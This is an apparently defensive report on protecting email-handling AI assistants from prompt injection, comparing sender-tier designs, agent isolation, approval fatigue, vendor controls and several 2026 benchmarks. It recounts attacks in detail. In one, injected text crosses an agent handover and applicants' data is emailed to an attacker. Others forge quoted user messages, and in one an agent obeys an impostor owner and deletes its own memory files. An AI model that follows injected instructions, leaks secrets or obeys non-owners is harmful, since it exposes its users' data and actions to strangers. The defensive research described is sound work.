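| CaMeL, retested by Peters-Gill and colleagues | 949 attacked tasks for each of five models | 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with it, 0.0% with an extended version | 21.6 points, or 24.8 with the extended version, on a separate set of 112 tasks |
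| FIDES | AgentDojo, with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, on GPT-4o | 152 without protection, 0 with FIDES and its policies | 16.0 points in the office suite, 29.0 in travel, 46.3 in banking, 45.7 in Slack |
| Reader and actor agents | 649 attacks on an email assistant, on GPT-5 mini | 649 with a single agent, 2 with separate agents, 0 with JSON as well | not measured |

The tests used different models and attacks, so these figures aren't a ranking. The 12.9% average in the CaMeL retest comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 at 36.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.6%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might. They also ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the test measures whether outside text can add actions, not whether it can change a recipient's address. Task completion fell less for the two strongest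 models, by 13.4 points.

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the retest exploited a handover between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the example of a request to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The agents that read and summarised the database followed their plans, but the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole instruction as its user's and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The extended version of CaMeL passes such text separately from the instruction, with its label attached. An organisation whose email assistant hands work to other agents needs the same arrangement, because otherwise the receiving agent treats a stranger's text as a trusted instruction.

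FIDES relied heavily on its policy checks. Without them, it let through 21 attacks, about as many as a less resource-intensive defence in which the model discards unneeded tools before it starts. The figure of zero for the full design leaves out three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successes and the researchers excluded after inspection. One reason for exclusion was that an attack changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions, so a false statement in a summary could count as harmless in this test.

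Cheng and Tsao started with 22,899 distinct attacks from an earlier public contest and kept the 649 that worked against GPT-5 mini in OpenClaw. The single agent's 100% failure rate therefore results from this selection. Model responses vary between runs, so some of the 649 would probably have failed on a second try without any defence. Separating the agents still made far more difference than the JSON format, which alone left 92 attacks successful. In the full design, injected content reached the actor's summary in 63.7% of cases, but the actor didn't follow it and no attacks succeeded. Cheng and Tsao tested no attacks written to survive the summary, so this result is little evidence of how the design would perform against an attacker who knows it.

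### When every session turns cold

A purchasing manager gets a lot of mail from strangers, so an assistant that follows the lowest-label rule might spend most of the day in cold sessions, unable to do anything without asking. The FIDES tests suggest that this objection is correct for a simple design. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Suite | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with labels and policy | FIDES with policy |
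|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Adding labels and a policy to an ordinary agent halved the number of tasks it completed in the office suite and cut the number by more than three quarters in Slack. FIDES recovered more than half of the office loss by keeping outside text in variables. In travel, the ordinary agent lost nothing because many of the tools may run in a low-trust session, while GPT-4o's trouble with variables held FIDES back. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

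This approach suits email work better than banking. Only 5% of the office tasks required the planning model to see outside text before choosing the next step, compared with about 43% in banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

The tests also treated every email body as untrusted, whoever sent it, so they don't measure how many tasks sender tiers would recover. One office task suggests that tiers would help. The user wanted a password reset link from the mailbox, and the agent returned the wrong one because it couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones.

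Separate sessions are the easiest remedy. The assistant can read strangers' mail in one session and deal with known suppliers in another, each with a fresh context. The Rule of Two applies per session for the same reason. Any memory the sessions share has to keep its labels, or text from cold senders will reach the session that handles known suppliers. Some work can't be divided this way. For example, a model has to read both a stranger's freight offer and the shipping firm's current prices to compare them. It can do this without tools and give the comparison to the manager, who makes the decision.

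Structured extraction passes on a small amount of information from a cold message and withholds the rest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* ranks answers by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the calendar tool uses without the planning model seeing its contents.

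A yes or no from a stranger's email still counts as cold, so the policy needs an explicit exception for this method, which is reasonable because one bit can't contain an instruction. But the stranger can still get a meeting created and choose who is invited, so the software should at least stop the tool from inviting anyone who isn't on record. The FIDES tests didn't include these restricted answers, so their benefit is unmeasured. The format alone gives little protection if one of its fields accepts any text. Attacks still got through Cheng and Tsao's JSON when a single agent did both jobs, because the model could copy instructions into the body summary.

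### Asking a person

Users can approve whatever the other remedies still block, but they get tired of doing so. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and that approving everything would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe.

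A test with dangerous commands provides stronger evidence. According to Hyrax, a blog that reported Anthropic's results, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89%. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with that classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. Commands are also harder to judge than emails, and a manager may well notice a wrong recipient more often than a programmer notices a harmful command. There appears to be no comparable test on email, but it would be unwise to assume that a manager gives her fiftieth approval of the day the same attention as her first.

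An organisation can respond by asking users for approval less often. Sender tiers make this possible for routine replies to known correspondents, which need no approval as long as the assistant has read no mail from a less trusted tier in that session. Software can also check the "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields against a fixed list of permitted recipients and refuse some messages outright instead of passing them to the user. Nylas suggests reserving human approval for the 5 to 10 percent of actions that carry real risk, though it gives no source for the estimate.

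Asking the user to approve larger decisions may also work better than asking about each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, and infers that they read plans carefully. Before the assistant opens any outside mail, the manager could approve a plan to send delivery confirmations to four named suppliers. In a design like CaMeL, nothing the assistant read afterwards could add a fifth recipient.

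The approval screen needs protection as well. If the model describes its own action, a stranger's email may have influenced the description, and the manager could approve "confirm delivery with Marta" without knowing the message has a second recipient. OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. Ordinary software should take these details from the tool call and display the full text, every recipient and every attachment. It should also show any cold messages the session has read.

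## Sender controls in current products

Some products already check senders between the mail server and the model, so an organisation that wants sender tiers doesn't have to build everything itself. For an ordinary office, the most relevant is a Microsoft rule that hides outside mail from Microsoft 365 Copilot. It entered public preview in June 2026.

### Microsoft's rule for outside mail

The rule is part of Microsoft Purview, the tools administrators use to control their organisation's data in Microsoft 365. Purview's data loss prevention (DLP) policies usually stop sensitive information from leaving the organisation, for example by blocking access to a document shared with outsiders. The DLP policies for Copilot limit what the assistant may process. Earlier ones could stop it from processing files and emails with a given sensitivity label, such as "Highly Confidential", while the new rule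 uses the sender instead of the label.

An administrator can create a policy for Copilot with the condition "Email is received from" set to "External users" and an action that prevents Copilot from processing the content. According to Microsoft's documentation, *Learn about using Microsoft Purview Data Loss Prevention to protect interactions*, the service then compares the sender's domain in the message's metadata with the tenant's accepted domains. (A tenant is an organisation's own Microsoft 365 environment, and its accepted domains are the ones it has set up as its own for mail.) If the sender's domain isn't among them, Copilot can't use the message for grounding, summarise it or cite it.

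The rule doesn't check the body of a message, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording an injection. The user can still open the message in the inbox, and Copilot still answers from internal mail and files. Microsoft presents the rule as a way to reduce the risk of prompt injection. It would have excluded the outside email that began EchoLeak.

Hiding the citation as well makes the rule stricter than the one for sensitivity labels. If a label bars Copilot from processing an item, the item can still appear in an answer's citations, though Copilot doesn't use its content. Strangers choose their own subject lines and display names, so it is safer to leave those out too.

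The rule is off by default, according to Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), a notice to administrators. Until someone turns it on, Copilot can still use strangers' mail. Microsoft (2026) states in its product roadmap that the rule also covers agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and publish to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The roadmap entry doesn't mention Copilot Cowork, which can forward whole threads, so an organisation that uses Cowork should test it separately. A Copilot policy has no effect on another company's assistant connected to the same mailbox.

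### Only two tiers

The Purview rule divides senders into internal and external. It would hide from Copilot five of the seven messages that the purchasing manager received in the earlier example, including Marta Lind's delivery confirmation and the bank's payment notice as well as the message from the lookalike domain and the job application. If the manager then asked Copilot which deliveries were running late, it could use only what her colleagues had written about them.

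One of the two messages left visible is the stranger's note that a colleague forwarded. The working scheme classes that message as cold because it contains the stranger's note. The Purview rule, as Microsoft describes it, checks only the sender's domain, and the colleague's domain is accepted.

Tony Redmond tested the preview in July 2026 for Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email*. He expects some organisations to object to the rule because too much valuable information comes from trusted partners. He was also surprised that the rule treats sister companies as outsiders. Microsoft lets a business link up to five tenants as a "multi-tenant organisation", a feature meant to establish trust between them, but mail from a linked tenant still counts as external. The documented condition covers all external users, with no list of exceptions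 for partners or sister tenants.

A workaround that predates the new rule might allow finer distinctions between senders. Kidd_Ip (2025) suggested on Microsoft's community forum creating a sensitivity label that denies Copilot permission to view or extract content. An automatic labelling policy in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, would then apply the label to incoming mail from outside the organisation. If the policy's conditions allowed it, an organisation could leave selected partners' mail unlabelled, giving those partners their own tier. Kidd_Ip recommended testing the policy in simulation mode but reported no results.

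The simple domain comparison may also treat forged mail as internal. Microsoft's description of the rule doesn't mention DMARC. If the rule checks only the domain, a forged message with the furniture maker's domain in the From line would count as internal once it got past the mail filters. The sorting procedure described earlier avoids this by treating mail as internal only if it came from a signed-in account. An administrator could check Purview's behaviour with a harmless test message that uses the company's domain and fails authentication.

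If the manager saves a stranger's PDF and uploads it into a Copilot prompt, the rule no longer has a sender to check, and DLP doesn't scan the contents of files uploaded into prompts. Calendar invitations also need testing, because Microsoft's documentation excludes them from the label rule and doesn't mention them under the rule for outside mail.

### Turning the rule on

The rule also applies to mail that users have already received. Redmond expects some people to think it blocks only new messages, and he points out that users can suddenly get different answers to the same prompt. On Monday the purchasing manager might ask what the shipping firm promised for Thursday and get the delivery time. If she asks again on Tuesday, after the policy takes effect, she might get nothing, even though Marta's email is still in the manager's inbox.

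Without an explanation, she could conclude that Marta never wrote. Copilot therefore displays a message that an organisational policy restricted some content. Microsoft has been making this message consistent across Copilot's locations, including Teams and Outlook on the web. Administrators can now choose where the link at the end of the message leads, as Redmond reports in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (2026). The furniture maker could link to a page explaining that Copilot ignores outside mail and that staff should search the inbox themselves.

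The rule may take much longer to start working than the four hours Microsoft's documentation allows for a policy update to reach Copilot. In Redmond's *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (2026), the block on outside mail took days, even though Purview's portal already showed synchronisation as complete and the settings looked correct. Redmond attributes the delay to background processing. This was one person's experience with preview software, so other organisations may see shorter delays. But an administrator who relied on the portal's status could believe that Copilot was ignoring strangers' mail while it was still reading it.

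Redmond's test is a better guide than the portal to whether the block is active. He asked Copilot to find a message from Google about "Google Payments". Once the block was working, Copilot couldn't find it, even though the message was still in his inbox. An administrator can send a message with a distinctive phrase from an outside account and repeat the search until Copilot no longer finds it. The organisation shouldn't treat the rule as active before then.

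### Limiting the rule to some users

An organisation might want the rule for its executives but not for a purchasing manager who works mostly with outside email. Sources differ on whether Purview allows this, largely because it has two ways to narrow a policy. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference* explains that an administrator can apply a policy to an administrative unit, a subset of the organisation's directory such as a department or region. For many of the services that DLP covers, an administrator can also choose which users or groups to include.

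Redmond suggests using an administrative unit for executives but doesn't report trying it. Microsoft's April 2026 documentation states that DLP policies for Copilot don't support administrative units, and the later version that describes the rule for outside mail repeats this. The second method appears to work. In *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, a walk-through for administrators, Asböck (2026) explains that the administrator chooses which internal users the policy covers, and that Copilot excludes outside mail for those users.

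The furniture maker can therefore probably limit the rule to its executives by selecting them directly. It should test one account inside the policy and one outside it, and avoid mixing groups and individuals until it has checked the result. In DLP policies for OneDrive, a mixed selection covers only the individuals who also belong to one of the selected groups. If Copilot policies work the same way, adding an assistant to a policy for the "Executives" group would leave nobody covered unless the assistant was also in that group.

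Protecting executives first makes sense because Copilot can access whatever the signed-in user can. But choosing which users to protect doesn't add a sender tier. The executives' Copilot loses access to mail from trusted partners, and a purchasing manager's Copilot stays as open to strangers as before.

### A preview until at least June 2027

Microsoft has moved the release date twice, which explains why published accounts disagree. In the first version of its notice, dated 5 May 2026, Microsoft planned to begin general availability in late July and finish in late August. By 24 June, its roadmap listed January 2027. So in July Redmond expected the release in late January, while Asböck wrote in August that it was scheduled for February, when the rollout was due to finish. Microsoft updated the notice on 6 November and now plans to begin the rollout in early June 2027 and finish by the end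 of that month.

Microsoft gave no reason for the latest delay. Redmond already thought the preview was unusually long when he expected it to end in January, and guessed that Microsoft wanted time to measure how well the rule worked and fix minor flaws. Organisations can use the rule during the preview, but Microsoft may still change how it works, so they should repeat their tests periodically.

### Refusing mail at the server

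Other products check the sender earlier. Nylas Agent Accounts, a beta service that gives software agents their own mailboxes, can refuse a message while another server is still trying to deliver it. Muhammad's developer post *Blocking Prompt Injection Before It Reaches Your LLM* describes rules that test the sender's address, domain or top-level domain (such as ".com"). Nylas stores nothing from a refused message and doesn't notify the developer's application, so the model never receives it.

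A developer can reverse a blocking rule to make an allowlist. For permitted domains *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, Nylas refuses a message from domain *d* if

*d* ≠ *d*₁ and *d* ≠ *d*₂ and … and *d* ≠ *d*ₙ

Mail from a permitted domain fails one of these conditions, so the block doesn't apply. The conditions must be joined by "and". If meeting one were enough, a list of two domains would block every sender, because no sender's domain can equal both. One rule holds up to 50 conditions, and longer allowlists need Nylas's separate list feature.

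This suits an agent with few correspondents, such as one that only collects login codes from the company's own systems. It would not suit the purchasing manager's inbox, because she would never see a new supplier's offer. Muhammad describes a milder version in which unknown senders' mail goes to a quarantine folder for a person to review. The agent processes only the inbox, so the model never receives the quarantined mail. A developer has to keep the agent restricted to the inbox, because an assistant that can search the whole mailbox could still find the folder.

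If the two options were combined, Nylas could sort mail into three tiers, delivering messages from permitted domains, refusing those from blocklisted senders and quarantining the rest. The tiers would control only delivery, so other software would have to decide whether the agent could draft a reply or change a record because of a delivered message.

If a temporary fault prevents Nylas from evaluating a blocking rule, its server returns code 451, which signals the sending server to try again later. Legitimate mail then usually arrives late instead of getting lost, and the fault doesn't let strangers through. A log records whether a rule match or a fault caused each block, which helps developers distinguish an attack from an outage.

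Muhammad claims that an allowlist makes injection from unknown senders "structurally impossible". That is true only if strangers can't use a permitted domain, and his post describes no SPF, DKIM or DMARC check. The log records a refusal before acceptance as "smtp_rcpt", which suggests that the allowlist is tested when the sending server gives the recipient's address. At that point the receiving server has only the envelope sender, which an attacker can fake, and DKIM and DMARC can't detect the forgery until the message itself arrives. Anyone relying on the allowlist should find out which address it tests and whether Nylas authenticates that address. Muhammad acknowledges that hostile text can come from a permitted domain and recommends confirmation before the agent sends, deletes or changes anything.

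### Choosing which mail starts a workflow

Software can also check the sender after delivery, when it decides whether a message should trigger the agent. Zoho, which sells business software including email, recommends this in its advice on separate allowlists for separate workflows. This is a proposed design, so Zoho's own mail product may not have such a setting.

The organisation loses no mail this way, as it would if the server refused messages. Zoho lists permissions to act separately, so an agent with access to a thread can't automatically forward it outside the company.

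An allowlist of who can start a workflow doesn't control what the agent reads afterwards. If a listed colleague asks the finance agent to check an invoice and the agent searches the mailbox, the results could include a stranger's email about the same invoice, even though that email couldn't have started the workflow. The organisation would need a second test at retrieval, which is where Purview applies its rule.

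### Marking outside text for the model

OpenClaw, a self-hosted assistant, treats people who message it differently from the material it reads. Its owner can restrict direct messages to an allowlist or to people who have completed a pairing procedure. Email from its Gmail connection counts as untrusted content, whoever sent it. According to OpenClaw, the emails and web pages the agent reads can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message it.

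Before external text reaches the model, OpenClaw surrounds it with markers that label it as external and untrusted. It also removes certain character sequences that some self-hosted models use to separate the system prompt, the user's request and the model's reply. Otherwise, a stranger could include such a sequence in an email to make the text after it look like part of the system prompt. The markers don't guarantee that the model will treat the text as untrusted, so OpenClaw also recommends limits on tools.

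The assistant has no sender tiers for email. It gives mail from a known sender, such as Marta Lind, the same markers as mail from a stranger. An organisation could add the sender's tier to the markers, but the model might still ignore it. Using the tier to choose which agent handles the message would be more reliable. Mail from known suppliers would go to an agent that can reply, and mail from strangers would go to an agent that can read it but has no tools.

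OpenClaw handles each Gmail message in a separate session, which keeps one email's text out of another's context, but the agent in that session keeps all its tools by default. Agents can also message each other by default, and an empty list of permitted pairs allows every pair, so leaving it empty doesn't limit which agents a reader agent can contact. Several settings named `allowUnsafeExternalContent`, including one for Gmail, bypass the protections for external content, and OpenClaw advises keeping them off in normal use.

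### "Trusted senders" at Ada

The name of a setting can be misleading. In Xobni's sample code, an agent carries out instructions from anyone on its list of trusted senders. Ada, whose agent answers customers' email, has a list of the same name, but it only exempts senders from the model that screens out automated messages. Their mail then goes through the same process as any customer's.

People who aren't on Ada's sender list can still write to the agent and get an answer, because the list isn't meant to keep strangers out. Listed senders have no more authority than ordinary customers. Ada accepts only individual addresses on the list, lets only administrators and owners change it, and warns that senders can forge addresses.

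Someone choosing a product should therefore ask what changes when an address goes on the list. The table compares where each control acts and what happens to senders who don't qualify.

| Control | Where it acts | What it tests | Tiers | If the sender doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purview rule for Copilot | when Copilot gathers material for an answer | sender's domain against the tenant's accepted domains | two: internal and external | Copilot can't use the message, but the user can still read it |
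| Nylas allowlist | at the mail server, before acceptance | sender's address, domain or top-level domain | two, or three with quarantine | the server refuses the message, or a rule moves it to a folder the agent doesn't process |
| Zoho's recommended allowlist | before a message starts a workflow | sender's address or domain, with a list for each workflow | two per workflow | the message stays in storage and starts nothing |
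| OpenClaw's direct-message allowlist | when someone messages the agent | whether the owner has allowed that person | two | the person can't direct the agent by message |
| OpenClaw's content markers | before external text reaches the model | whether the text is external, regardless of sender | one for all email | not applicable: the model reads all email as marked text |
| Ada's trusted senders | when Ada screens for automated mail | individual email address | two, for this screening only | Ada may dismiss the message as automated, but otherwise handles it normally |

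## How much weight language models give to the sender

An organisation whose product has no sender controls could let the model judge how much to trust a sender. The assistant can usually see the From line, and a developer can tell it in the system prompt to be wary of strangers. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that models treat a message differently depending on who seems to have sent it. But the models rely on names, job roles and the story in the text, all of which an attacker can write.

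### The ClawSafety benchmark

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents with 120 attacks, eight for each combination of five lines of work and three channels. The hostile text arrives through one of these channels: an email from an apparently trusted colleague, a web page, or a skill file, which contains standing instructions that the agent treats as operating procedure.

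Each test is a conversation of 64 turns. For the first 45, the user asks general questions and has the agent read through a realistic workspace of 50 to 60 files. The agent then comes across the hostile text, which in the email cases sits among 14 to 20 genuine messages. In the last 16 turns, the user asks for reports and email drafts, which give the agent chances to leak what it has read. An attack counts as successful only if the agent fully completes the harmful action. Wei and colleagues ran every case three times, for a total of 2,520 runs, and took the majority result. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

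| Model | Framework | Skill file | Email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 55.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenClaw | 72.5 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenClaw | 77.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | OpenClaw | 82.5 | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenClaw | 90.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nanobot | 50.0 | 62.5 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | NemoClaw | 58.3 | 58.3 | 20.8 |

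On OpenClaw, attacks succeeded against every model more often through a colleague's email than through a web page, but less often than through a skill file. Wei and colleagues attribute this to how much the agent trusts each channel. That is plausible, but the attacks also differed between channels. The web attacks took 23 rounds of design before one worked reliably, so part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of writing an effective web attack.

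The email figures probably overstate what an outsider could do with only an address. In one finance attack, an email asked for a payment to go to a fraudulent bank routing number. Early versions failed because the agent compared the number with other files and found that it didn't match. The version that worked also had the false number in an audit trail, a list of payees and two sets of meeting notes, which a stranger writing to the furniture maker couldn't edit.

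The choice of framework mattered about as much as some changes of model. When Wei and colleagues moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from OpenClaw to Nanobot, a lighter framework, the success rate for email rose from 45.0% to 62.5%. On NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, it was 58.3%. These comparisons are less reliable than they look because the reported figures seem to conflict. No whole number of successes out of 40 cases gives 33.3% or 58.3%, while 24 cases per channel would fit all six figures for the other frameworks. But the total of 2,520 runs implies that every combination was tested on all 120 cases. If the other frameworks were tested on a smaller set, the selection of cases could explain some of the difference.

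The models also differed in the kinds of harm they caused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked planted secrets into its reports and drafts in 65% of the cases designed to test for this, but it never forwarded credentials to an unauthorised address or destroyed files. GPT-5.1 did each of these in 60% or more of the relevant cases. A model can therefore resist an obviously dangerous request and still put confidential details into an email the user is about to send.

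### What a familiar name is worth

One smaller experiment comes close to measuring the effect of a sender's identity. The ClawSafety workspaces name the user's colleagues, and the hostile emails use the same names. In eight leak cases, all involving server operations and each with five planted secrets, Wei and colleagues replaced every name in the workspace with a job title and left the hostile content unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 secrets when the workspace used names and 19 when it used only titles.

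Wei and colleagues conclude that the agent was checking whether the sender matched someone in the workspace, and that removing the names prevented a match. If so, anyone could pass the check by using a name from the company's website. The attacker in this benchmark only spoofs a colleague's address. Such a message would normally fail DMARC, so the sorting procedure described earlier would hold it before the model read the name.

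Eight cases with one model are weak evidence, and the explanation may not cover all of them. Each line of work has only about three leak cases per channel, so the eight must come from more than one channel, and some channels, such as skill files and web pages, have no sender to match. The titles may have made the agent more careful for some other reason. Even with them, it still leaked nearly half the secrets.

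The design notes report that a treasurer's request for settlement data succeeded where a request from the chief financial officer failed. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that the agent gives more weight to whether a request fits the sender's job than to the sender's rank. But the treasurer asked for something specific and the finance chief asked for a broad summary, so the wording may have made the difference. The notes also report that agents rejected mail from unknown addresses whatever it said, but this is an impression Wei and colleagues formed while building the attacks. The benchmark has no set of cases that sends the same hostile text once from a colleague and once from a stranger.

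### Commands and plain statements

The wording of a message can matter more than its source. Wei and colleagues compared three web pages with the same styling, each claiming a compliance problem in the user's systems. Two of them told the agent to change a record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked both claims against the local files and messages and refused to make the changes. In one case, however, it repeated the attacker's value in its warning, which the scoring counts as a partial compromise. The third page only reported a mismatch, and the agent passed this false finding on to a vice-president as a serious obstacle without checking it.

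Three pages are too few to establish a rule, and none was an email. Still, the result fits the stranger's note about a supplier's new bank account, which also contains no command.

### Owners and everyone else

An agent also has to know whose instructions to follow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own accounts for email and the chat service Discord, then let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had an owner, and no one else was supposed to have authority over it.

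The agents carried out most requests from other people that did not look openly harmful. A researcher who cited a deadline got one agent to list 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then give him the text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but disclosed it when he asked for the whole email that contained it.

When a researcher changed his Discord display name to the owner's, the agent detected that his permanent user number hadn't changed and refused. When he then opened a new private channel under the same false name, the agent treated him as its owner and deleted the files that held its memory and configuration.

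A researcher emailed two agents from his own address, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor controlled the owner's accounts. Neither agent believed him, but they confirmed their decision by asking the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts he had said was compromised. If an impostor had controlled that account, the agents would have received the same reassurance.

The agent that accepted the false name ran on Kimi K2.5, and the two that refused the email ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so these cases don't show that agents are safer with email than with chat. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and they give no rates for them.

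They attribute this to the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", a stable record of whom they serve, whom they are dealing with and what they owe to each. Without one, the agents tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or forceful. OpenClaw's system prompt states who the owner is, but the model cannot verify that a message comes from that person. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent user number to the agent's instructions. The equivalent for email is an address at a verified domain, and a program can compare the sender's address with it more reliably than a model can.

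### Telling the model to check

The system prompt can greatly affect how many phishing emails a model lets through. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested ten system prompts on eleven models, with each model deciding whether to open or block the links in an email. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, let through under 1% of phishing emails with a prompt that stressed security and 97% with one that stressed efficiency.

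The best prompts told the models to check, among other things, whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. With these prompts, the models caught up to 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate ones. Litvak then isolated 73 phishing emails that passed this check because the attacker had registered one domain and used it for both the address and the link. On these emails, the detection rate fell by up to half. When the models explained why they let a message through, 98% of the explanations fitted the rule in the prompt.

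Narrow instructions also made some good models worse, by up to 19 percentage points, apparently because the models stopped checking anything the instructions didn't mention. The low rate of wrongly blocked mail is partly due to the test set, in which 98.4% of legitimate emails linked to the sender's own domain. Ordinary business mail fits this pattern less often, since a supplier may well link to a document on someone else's file-sharing service.

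Litvak concludes that the model probably needs outside evidence, such as a lookup of the domain's age. The sorting procedure also checks whether the organisation has the domain on record, because a fraudster who makes his domains match each other still can't add them to the furniture maker's supplier list.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those in ClawSafety, and some do much better. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, October 2026) gave agents the sender, subject, text and links of an email and asked them to choose an action. The six main models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, recognised every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none.

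Tan and colleagues then had another model write new phishing emails and improve its method using each agent's responses. Claude Sonnet 5 still recognised all of them and never complied. GPT-5.4 missed many but complied less often. Four of nine other agents recognised fewer than 10% of the emails from the most general version of the attack and complied with more than 45%. An organisation that doesn't know which model its vendor uses can't tell which of these results applies to its assistant.

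The emails that got through tended to read like part of a job already under way, with references to earlier discussions and agreed next steps. Across 180 tests, this framing correlated weakly with missed detection (0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1), while displays of authority and urgency correlated weakly with better detection. A follow-up test was consistent with both associations. When Tan and colleagues removed the framing, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 58%, and when they replaced it with authority and urgency, the rate rose to 100%. Judging by the percentages, each batch probably had only about twelve phishing emails.

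Tan and colleagues found that a stranger can supply the signs of a relationship in the text itself, but they didn't test the sender's identity separately. The purchasing manager would know that she has never discussed a project with this person, and her organisation's records would show it too. A model that sees only the message can't check the claim. An organisation can measure how much the sender's identity affects its own system by sending harmless test messages with identical text from a recorded address and an unknown one.

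### Context that an attacker can fake

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the difficulty is not specific to any particular model. They draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and under what authority it is sent. The same email can be a proper request or an attack, depending on whether its claims are true. For example, a request for a travel refund that says the head of department has approved it is proper only if she has.

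Suppose that *w* is the true state of affairs. The agent never sees *w* itself. It sees

*O*(*w*) = (*z*(*w*), *u*(*w*))

where *z* is the evidence it has been able to verify and *u* is everything else it has read. Now take two cases, *w*₁, in which a request is legitimate, and *w*₂, in which an attacker has faked it, and suppose that *O*(*w*₁) = *O*(*w*₂). The agent can't tell them apart, so it must act with the same probability *p* in both:

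- chance of carrying out the attack in *w*₂: *p*
- chance of blocking the legitimate request in *w*₁: 1 − *p*

The probability that the attack succeeds and the probability that the honest request is blocked add up to 1, so any policy that lowers the first raises the second by the same amount. A more intelligent model has the same tradeoff, because the information it needs to tell the two apart is missing.

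In experiments, an attacking model wrote emails meant to make an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send an email when its user had asked only for a summary. Ordinary attempts worked 0.67% of the time. With feedback and up to 45 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user in the quoted thread, and the assistant treated the forged message as the user's permission. The attacking model had the assistant's system prompt from the start and received more detailed feedback than a real attacker would. But the finished emails also worked on other models without further changes, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

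The sorting procedure would mark this forged quotation as cold, because it matches nothing in the organisation's stored mail.

Trusted senders can also ask for more than they are entitled to. In another test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, the user let a named person direct the agent within a certain area, and that person then asked for something outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time when it had no history with the person, and 7.0% after seeing up to ten legitimate requests. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 36.2% and 24.5%. The model therefore has to check both that a request comes from Marta Lind and that it falls within her authority, which covers only her firm's deliveries.

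Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the impossibility argument applies only if two such indistinguishable cases exist, which depends on what the agent can verify. They list cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, asking the user and checking outside records as ways to tell the cases apart. Each method covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent, so they expect the problem to grow as agents act more independently. But for a purchasing assistant with a narrow set of actions, a few checks, such as DMARC and the supplier record, may cover most of the claims that matter.

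They also warn that a system which ignores all outside claims will ignore true ones, such as a manager's approval. Sender tiers partly share this problem. If a message claims an approval that the software can't confirm, the assistant has to ask the manager, who may remember giving it.

### Why the tier belongs outside the model

These results are a good reason to assign and enforce sender tiers in ordinary software. The model's judgement changes with the framework and the system prompt, and a vendor can change either without telling its customers. That judgement also depends largely on text the attacker controls. A program that compares a verified domain with a supplier list gives the same result however well written the email is. It can then use the session labels described earlier to withhold tools, even if the message has fooled the model.

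Claude Sonnet 5's perfect score doesn't show that this is unnecessary, because it comes from single emails in small batches, written by an attacker whose methods will improve.

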